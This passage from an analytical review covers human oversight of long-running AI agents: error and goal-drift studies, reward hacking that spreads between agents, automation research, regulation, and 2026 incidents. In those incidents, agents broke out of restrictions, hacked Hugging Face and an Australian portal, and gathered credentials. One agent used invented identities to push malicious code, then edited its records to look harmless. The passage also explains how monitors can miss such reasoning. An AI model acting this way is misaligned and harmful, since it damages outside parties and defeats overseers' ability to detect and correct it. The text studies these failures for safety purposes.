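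That does not prove that asking caused the improvement. Agents that ask may be more careful in general, and some tasks may make it easier both to ask and to stay within bounds. Real users also often lack the patience of the simulated user, which answered every message and was instructed to refuse any unauthorised proposal. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone treats asking as the cause.

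In 313 runs, an agent took an unauthorised action and also contacted the user at some point. In 214 of those runs, the agent did not contact the user until after its first unauthorised action.

Qu and colleagues found a much larger difference. They describe OpenHands, one of the four products they tested, as a framework that asks before continuing. It was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its caution doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much.

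If asking for confirmation explains this gap, the gap is strong evidence that a shorter feedback distance reduces errors. But the four products also differ in their built-in instructions and tools, and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. In AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, but gave every framework the same task information and business tools. They found overstepping in 18.1% of OpenHands runs, against 19.7% and 19.6% in the other two frameworks. This suggests that OpenHands was so cautious in the earlier study probably because of how the researchers had set it up, and not necessarily because it asked for confirmation. A better test would use a single framework and switch the requests for confirmation on and off at random.

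Neither study measures what happens over long periods. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes or 35 turns, and caution that failures that emerge over days or repeated sessions may not appear in their results.

### Whether errors become more likely during a task

In METR's tests of task length, nobody helps the agent once it has started, so the further it is into a task, the longer it has gone without human input. If the failure rate were constant, as Ord first proposed, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

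A slightly more flexible formula allows the failure rate to change during a task:

chance of getting through t minutes without failing = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. As a task goes on, the failure rate stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. METR's ratios correspond to a k of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that Gus Hamilton fitted this formula to METR's data and got k values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. These results persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant rate. With a k of 0.6, an agent 100 minutes into a task would fail at about 40% of the rate per minute it had at 10 minutes.

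If the rate of harmful errors fell in the same way, each extra hour without supervision would add less risk than the one before, although the total risk would still grow. But mixing easy and hard tasks may make the rate appear to fall when it doesn't, as Zhao showed and Ord himself had suggested in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao also analysed repeated runs of the same METR tasks and found no sign of falling rates. In an older dataset, the runs suggested rising rates for all five leading models, if several assumptions hold. The evidence for a rise is fragile, however, because none of the ten leading models in a newer dataset showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

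Zhao's experiments are more direct because they track errors step by step. A model starts with a number, multiplies it by the next entry in one list, adds the next entry in another, and repeats this 24 or 48 times. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 when the problem continued to step 48. Errors were also more common in the second half of the longer problems, and the share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant error rate would predict.

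Zhao also came close to testing the effect of a correction by giving the model steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct halfway value. Its error rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short problem. So on this task, errors became more likely as the work went on, and restarting from a correct value undid the increase.

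This is the kind of evidence that would support Buterin's claim, but it comes from a small open model doing arithmetic without tools. The fresh start may have helped because the new problem had shorter lists, because the model could no longer see its earlier reasoning, or both. It also required someone to supply a correct halfway value. With a real agent, a person would have to check the work so far and restart the agent from a version known to be right, which takes far more effort than reading a summary and typing "continue".

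None of this measures harm, and an agent may delete a database while succeeding at everything else. A statistical method for studying harmful actions already exists. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and estimates, at each step, the chance that an agent that has not yet taken a particular action will take it. Researchers could apply this method to unauthorised actions over several days.

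### Goal drift

An agent can also keep working competently while moving away from the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (Arike et al., 2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about as much text as a novel. The researchers gave agents a goal, exposed them to competing goals, and compared their behaviour with a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure.

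In follow-up tests, agents tended to continue patterns in their accumulated text more as that text grew, which suggests a cause. Yue's instruction disappeared from the agent's history, whereas here the instruction is still present but later text increasingly outweighs it. In both cases the agent follows its user less closely as the history grows, and a person repeating the instruction might help.

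Newer models seem to resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to the goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often carried on in the same direction.

That matters for systems in which one model takes over from another. The Automaton, for example, switches to a cheaper model when its credit runs low. If it then earned enough to return to a leading model, that model would take over whatever the cheaper one had been doing, possibly before any person had looked at the work.

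### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another, such as reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat and break its instructions by writing code just to satisfy the test.

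Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The figures below come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw before submitting | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
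| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Cheating did sometimes start without a planted example. In teams with an empty record of earlier work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, which Vaid traced to a single sentence about which code the system would accept. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

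Cheating carried over to new work if the agent kept its memory. When agents worked on a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after an empty record. As in Zhao's arithmetic problems, starting afresh removed most of the effect.

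To study a larger organisation, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

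The rise from 11% to 30% is an example of errors growing without correction. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was only 12%. But both the warnings and the cheats came from other agents, and Vaid did not vary how soon or how often a person looked at the work. These results therefore show that correction can contain this kind of error, but not how long people can safely wait before stepping in.

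Some of the team experiments suggest that delaying a warning could make it less effective. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the record did not show whether a teammate's cheat had passed, but 82% did if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. An automatic check can accept a cheat within seconds, so a person who reviews the work at the end of the day would usually be warning agents after the cheat had been accepted.

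## Whether people can supervise long-running agents

An agent's mistakes matter less if a person catches them. Summer Yue had only just given her agent a job when she noticed, within minutes, that it was deleting her emails, though her messages did not stop it. Someone whose agent has worked without trouble for nine hours may not be watching at all. Psychologists were studying this kind of inattention decades before AI agents existed.

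### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they think its human operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

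Monitoring a system is hard when little happens. Experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. A common remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert people to a problem so that they don't have to watch constantly, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks.

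Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. Many programmers who now review an agent's code likewise learned by writing code themselves.

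Operators also cannot verify a computer's decisions as they happen, because companies install computers to decide faster than people or to take more into account. Operators can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitoring job "an impossible task" when the company automated because human judgement was not good enough.

AI agents are easier to supervise than industrial plants in that a user can usually pause an agent without causing an accident, and its log remains available to anyone with time to read it. They are harder to supervise because a plant has a fixed set of dials with known safe ranges, whereas an agent may do something nobody anticipated and describe it in pages of text.

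### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026). They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They first argue that supervising an agent adds to a person's workload, because the person must judge its plan, its choice of tools and the consequences of each step while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces output faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts. They show automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong) and anchoring (letting a suggestion they have already seen sway their own judgement). In research by Dhanorkar and colleagues that the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its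 tests. That assumption fails if the agent wrote the code just to satisfy the tests, as many of Vaid's agents did.

Over time, people who hand over the hard parts of their work lose the knowledge they need to judge it, and beginners may never learn enough to judge it. Training could make the problem worse. AI companies train models partly on people's reactions, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever is confident and easy to skim. Models trained on those approvals could learn to produce more output like that, which would make the next reviewer less careful, even though no one intended it.

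The evidence for these steps is uneven. Decades of research on automation support the claim that people miss errors when they watch a machine that usually works, and the finding that 36 participants confidently overlooked a coding agent's silent defects is consistent with this. The claim about lasting loss of skill rests more on studies of people who let AI do a task than on studies of people who oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, but that is little evidence about someone checking a list of file deletions. They describe the training loop only as a potential one. A direct test would follow the same overseers for months and count how many planted errors they caught.

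One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Still, people do seem to adapt somewhat, since Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often.

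### How to keep reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues want both developers and the organisations that use agents to support reviewers. Their proposals include these:

| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | The reviewer records their own decision before seeing the agent's |
| Approval fatigue | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
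| Fading attention | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long or high-stakes jobs |
| Fading skill | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Pressure to approve | Reviewers do not benefit from approving, and have no targets for output |
| Unknown quality of review | The organisation plants known errors in the agent's work, and checks whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same |

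Planting errors is probably the most informative of these, because it shows whether a reviewer would catch a real mistake. Bainbridge warned against the similar idea of making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. But some loss of trust might be welcome when reviewers trust an agent too much.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. A reviewer who knows that managers time each review can leave the page open for longer. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The time required may be a bigger obstacle, since breaks, unassisted practice and second reviewers use up some of the time the agent saves.

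### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Two of these researchers had already proposed a firmer limit. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They examined how giving an agent more control affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They expected both benefits and risks to grow for some values, including efficiency, but mainly more risk for privacy, safety and security.

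The paper's central argument against full autonomy is that developers' safeguards may not cover what an agent does once it can write new code. Developers can restrict an agent that uses only the code they provide, for instance by blocking it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create ways of acting that they did not foresee. Steps that each look safe can also combine into something harmful. The paper finds no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and recommends semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

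Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example shows the value of human judgement, but those people had independent evidence, which a user who sees only the agent's own summary lacks.

The definition is hard to apply to an ordinary coding agent, which routinely writes and runs new code even if a programmer approves every command. Whether such an agent meets the definition depends on what "beyond constraints" means. The Automaton is a clearer case, because it can rewrite its own program and its creator has no command for approving an action beforehand.

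Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should also keep some control over artificial general intelligence, which some people hope will help solve problems such as hunger. They consider the opposing views that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and that autonomous systems could make up for human error.

### When people are the weaker part

The case for autonomy starts with the limits of human checking. Requiring approval for every action slows the work and may add little safety if people stop reading the requests. Checking can even make results worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload.

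Some work is also too fast for people to supervise. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. By the same reasoning, an agent may do fast work unsupervised only if its automatic safeguards are reliable or its owner can bear the worst loss.

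Driverless cars provide some of the best evidence that removing the human can improve safety. Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

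Waymo has an interest in the result, and the comparison involves some judgement. The company raises the figure for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes. Crashes of all kinds were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco.

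IIHS also points out that partially automated cars, which require a driver to stay alert and ready to take over, have different risks. Monotony reduces drivers' attention, and many drivers trust the system too much. This is the problem Bainbridge described, and it means that adding a bored supervisor does not necessarily make a machine safer.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets. The 82% figure does not show how the cars compare on freeways, and a system that does well in one setting may do worse in another.

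### How far driving is a guide to other agents

Driving has several features that most agent work lacks. The task is narrow, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Feedback is frequent, since the scene changes whenever the car moves, and crashes are easy to notice. People drive on the same streets, so researchers can compare the cars' crash rate with a human one.

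There is no safety measure like crashes per million miles for an agent that answers email one hour and moves money the next. Its failures can also go unnoticed, because an agent can exceed its authorization and still complete the task, as agents that overstepped in AuthorizationBench usually did.

Measuring rare harms takes a great deal of experience. Waymo estimates that human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 5 million miles. Even a self-driving car that never had one would need to drive about 14 million miles before luck became an unlikely explanation (at the usual 5% threshold). Similarly, an agent's owner would need a long record of similar jobs to show that it makes fewer irreversible mistakes than a person, and most owners lack such a record.

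Waymo's record is good evidence that an unsupervised machine can outperform people at a task where someone counts the failures. It supports letting agents work alone on specific tasks, such as sorting invoices, once someone has measured their errors on those tasks. It is weak evidence for giving the same autonomy to a general assistant with access to everything its owner has.

### Fewer and better-placed human decisions

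Most practical proposals fall between approving everything and approving nothing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, includes human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. Instead it combines approval at chosen points with live monitoring, review of work in batches and help from other AI systems. For an agent that clears old files from a company's server, this approach might work as follows:

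1. **Sort the actions.** The agent may read and list files freely, but needs approval before it permanently erases anything or emails a customer. Singapore's government framework has four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.
2. **Stage the changes.** The agent moves files to a holding folder instead of erasing them, and an employee reviews the whole batch and restores anything that should not be there.
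3. **Pause when unsure.** If the agent finds a kind of file it has not handled before, it leaves the file alone and asks.
4. **Widen autonomy as reliability is shown.** After months without a mistake, the company lets the agent erase temporary files unasked. It withdraws the permission if errors appear.

Sorting and staging are the most reliable steps because they don't depend on the agent's judgement, but staging is possible only for some work. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people can reverse code that an agent commits to a version-control system, but not commands that it sends to a chemical plant. Pausing is less reliable because the agent has to recognise what it doesn't know, which the theorems about asking for help also require.

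Asking less often reduces fatigue, but an employee who receives one request a month may have lost touch with the work. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might require the most investment in training. The employee will also need time to catch up, as the plant operators Bainbridge described did before a shift, so the agent has to wait and show the employee the files themselves rather than a summary.

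### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A medical pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 widens an AI's autonomy in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI from the company Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

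These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500. Even 500 cases without a serious mistake would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That much evidence may be acceptable for an acne cream, which patients can usually stop using if it irritates their skin, but it would be weak for a drug that can do lasting damage. The record also applies only to the version of the AI the physicians reviewed, so a major update would be a reason to start counting again.

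An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by drug class is a useful precaution because a good record with one type of medicine is little evidence of how the AI will do with another. But a bad renewal after the first 250 has about a 90% chance of going unreviewed. If the AI kept repeating the same mistake, a physician would on average first see it at about the tenth occurrence.

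Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot in an April 2026 letter. According to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter. The department presents such agreements as temporary, closely monitored experiments, not product endorsements. Utah approved the acne pilot less than six months after the letter. The state and its medical board evidently disagreed about how much evidence is needed before an AI may act alone, and scheduled reviews cannot resolve that disagreement.

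### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar.

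None of this applies yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

*Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, doubts that Article 14 of the EU AI Act suits agents. Article 14 assumes that an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing it is technically possible. An emergency switch that responds to particular events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is difficult when an agent faces unfamiliar situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an agent that has already sent a payment may not have one.

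The Act also requires less of the companies that use these systems than of those that build them. A company that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and suspend it if certain risks arise. But *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the company has no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures the provider designed.

Many agents may fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The boundaries are unclear, and experts who examined 106 uses of AI could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The Automaton has no intended use beyond earning money, so Article 14 would probably not cover it.

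Legislators may have intended the poor fit. A strict reading of Article 14 would keep an agent that decides who gets into a school off the market if nobody can follow or stop it. But the text requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", which allows a looser reading. Mitchell and colleagues have a different complaint, that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it.

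## From accidents to permanent loss of human control

Railway got PocketOS's database back, and Summer Yue could probably restore most of her emails. In both cases somebody still had the means to repair the damage. Buterin warned about an outcome that nobody could repair, but he did not explain how agents like the Automaton might lead to one. To check his warning, one has to fill in the steps. It seems to need at least four premises:

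1. Agents become capable of doing harm on a large scale.
2. Some of them pursue goals, or use methods, that no person chose.
3. Because people give them little feedback, this goes on without anyone noticing in time.
4. The agents gain so many resources or copies that people can no longer correct them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. Showing that an accident can happen does not show that it would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, or that people could not recover. The paper also separates three outcomes that Buterin's phrase could cover: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.

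Someone can find each of the four premises plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all four being true would be about 6%. This figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out other ways the same outcome could happen, such as people deliberately using AI to seize power.

### Three cases from the summer of 2026

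In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. Agents that got stuck found ways around both restrictions, exchanging messages through an internal service and looking for help on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset, a leak that nobody can fully undo once outsiders have seen the data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

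METR investigated the incident independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected only a few agents to have broken out, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

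The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer to their task, because they had found a general way to cheat. But some had read online that the grading also checked how an agent had found the answer, so they kept looking for a proper solution to copy. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this.

The Australian case began with a harmless task, researching public spending on medicines. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that an agent in an internal OpenAI exercise was doing this research on 18 June when it broke into a government portal. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had reached both public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. The agent did not reach anyone's medical records. *OpenAI apologizes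 for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department.

The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, in which seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

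In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it called the margin narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

All three cases happened during AI developers' or testers' own work, and the models in the two cybersecurity tests had fewer safeguards than the public versions. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would do such things, but better evidence of what current models can do and how well expert organisations keep track of them.

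### Whether agents can do harm on a large scale

There is now strong evidence that agents are capable enough to break into computers. The OpenAI agents got through the defences of two technology companies by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several systems. It expects many other models, including open ones, to catch up soon.

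Breaking into a company is much less serious than harming humanity. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customers, and in the UK test one careful maintainer stopped the worst attempt. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that later failures will have far greater consequences as models improve. That forecast is reasonable, but the incident cannot confirm it.

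What matters is capability relative to the means of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the difference the capability–control gap and writes it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of companies, governments and technical safeguards to monitor and stop them. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the formula is shorthand and cannot produce a real number. It does help to show why faster progress in AI is not automatically fatal. If control starts with a large margin, the gap can widen for years before control becomes inadequate. It can also stay constant at a level that is already unsafe.

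### Unchosen methods or unchosen goals

Many news reports said these agents had gone "rogue". Techdirt objects that the word is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. "Rogue" suggests a machine that turns against its makers for its own reasons, which the investigations do not describe. AISI concluded that its agent acted to complete the task AISI had set. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test.

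The word also draws attention away from the people who set up the work. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Before the Hugging Face incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and it says the agent did not escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Careful use of the word does not guarantee an accurate account, since Techdirt itself lists the UK case among three incidents of agents evading containment.

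The criticism is fair but limited, because an agent can be dangerous without having motives of its own. It might deceive a stranger just to finish its assignment. The cases are good evidence that agents use methods nobody chose, but weaker evidence that they adopt goals nobody gave them.

The closest thing to a new goal appeared at OpenAI, where some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Theorists have long predicted that agents would gather resources because resources help with almost any goal, and this looks like a small example. Another agent recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

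Other agents refused. One called the activity on the message board "clearly unethical", and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. The agents therefore did not all share a single plan. But 700 of them took part, and the few dissenters did not stop the attack.

### What happened when researchers replayed the UK attack

During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", and AISI wanted to know whether it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, then let it continue in a simulation.

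The edits added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they asked it directly instead, it usually answered after about four edits that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. The model could therefore give the right answer when asked and still act against it while working.

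Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming given how plain the instruction was. However, the instruction appeared in the agent's own notes, and a message from its user might have carried more weight.

The researchers think Mythos 5 was doing something like motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a conclusion shapes the argument for it. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Their explanation is tentative because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

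They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether other models would do the same.

| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates for the newer Claude models may not reflect better conduct, because those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently elsewhere. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may instead overstate its tendency to cause harm. In 89% of runs it concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have thought that nothing it did would matter.

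When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles. More capable models could overcome more of these, so GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than it looks.

It is hard to tell how common such conduct is outside these tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions. Anthropic knew of four cases in which Claude had acted against outside systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet, and it searched a very large set of transcripts for more. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, finding no other cases of similar severity.

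That makes severe cases rare on average across millions of transcripts, but the rate can still be high in particular conditions. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 crossed the line in about a fifth of its runs. The conditions that seem to matter are a very hard task, open access to the outside world and no explicit rule against using it, and a company might create all three by accident.

### How long nobody noticed

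| Case | Agents acted against outsiders | The organisation running them noticed | The people affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the breach itself |
| Australian health portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| UK test | 25–28 July | 28 July | During the attempt, when someone challenged the code |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the incident before the company whose agents were responsible did. In the Australian case, OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited several weeks before emailing a general government address. OpenAI has apologised and said it had wanted to give the government a full account. Measured to the point when the Australian government could act, the feedback distance was 12 weeks, and OpenAI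 knew about the breach for almost a third of that time.

These delays support the premise that harmful conduct can go unnoticed, but they do not show that it was undetectable. OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant the May sighting was. In the UK, AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

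People seem to have stopped each of these agents once they looked, but we can only know this about the incidents that were discovered. Companies may also keep quiet about incidents they know of. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German wiki as another message board in the spring, and that the company did not disclose it for weeks. According to Techdirt, the agents had also imitated the name of one of the site's administrators.

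Monitoring could also become less effective. In the UK test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model that persuades itself its target is simulated may produce reasoning that looks innocent to a monitor. They cite a separate incident in which Anthropic judged that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct.

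### Whether agents could put themselves beyond correction

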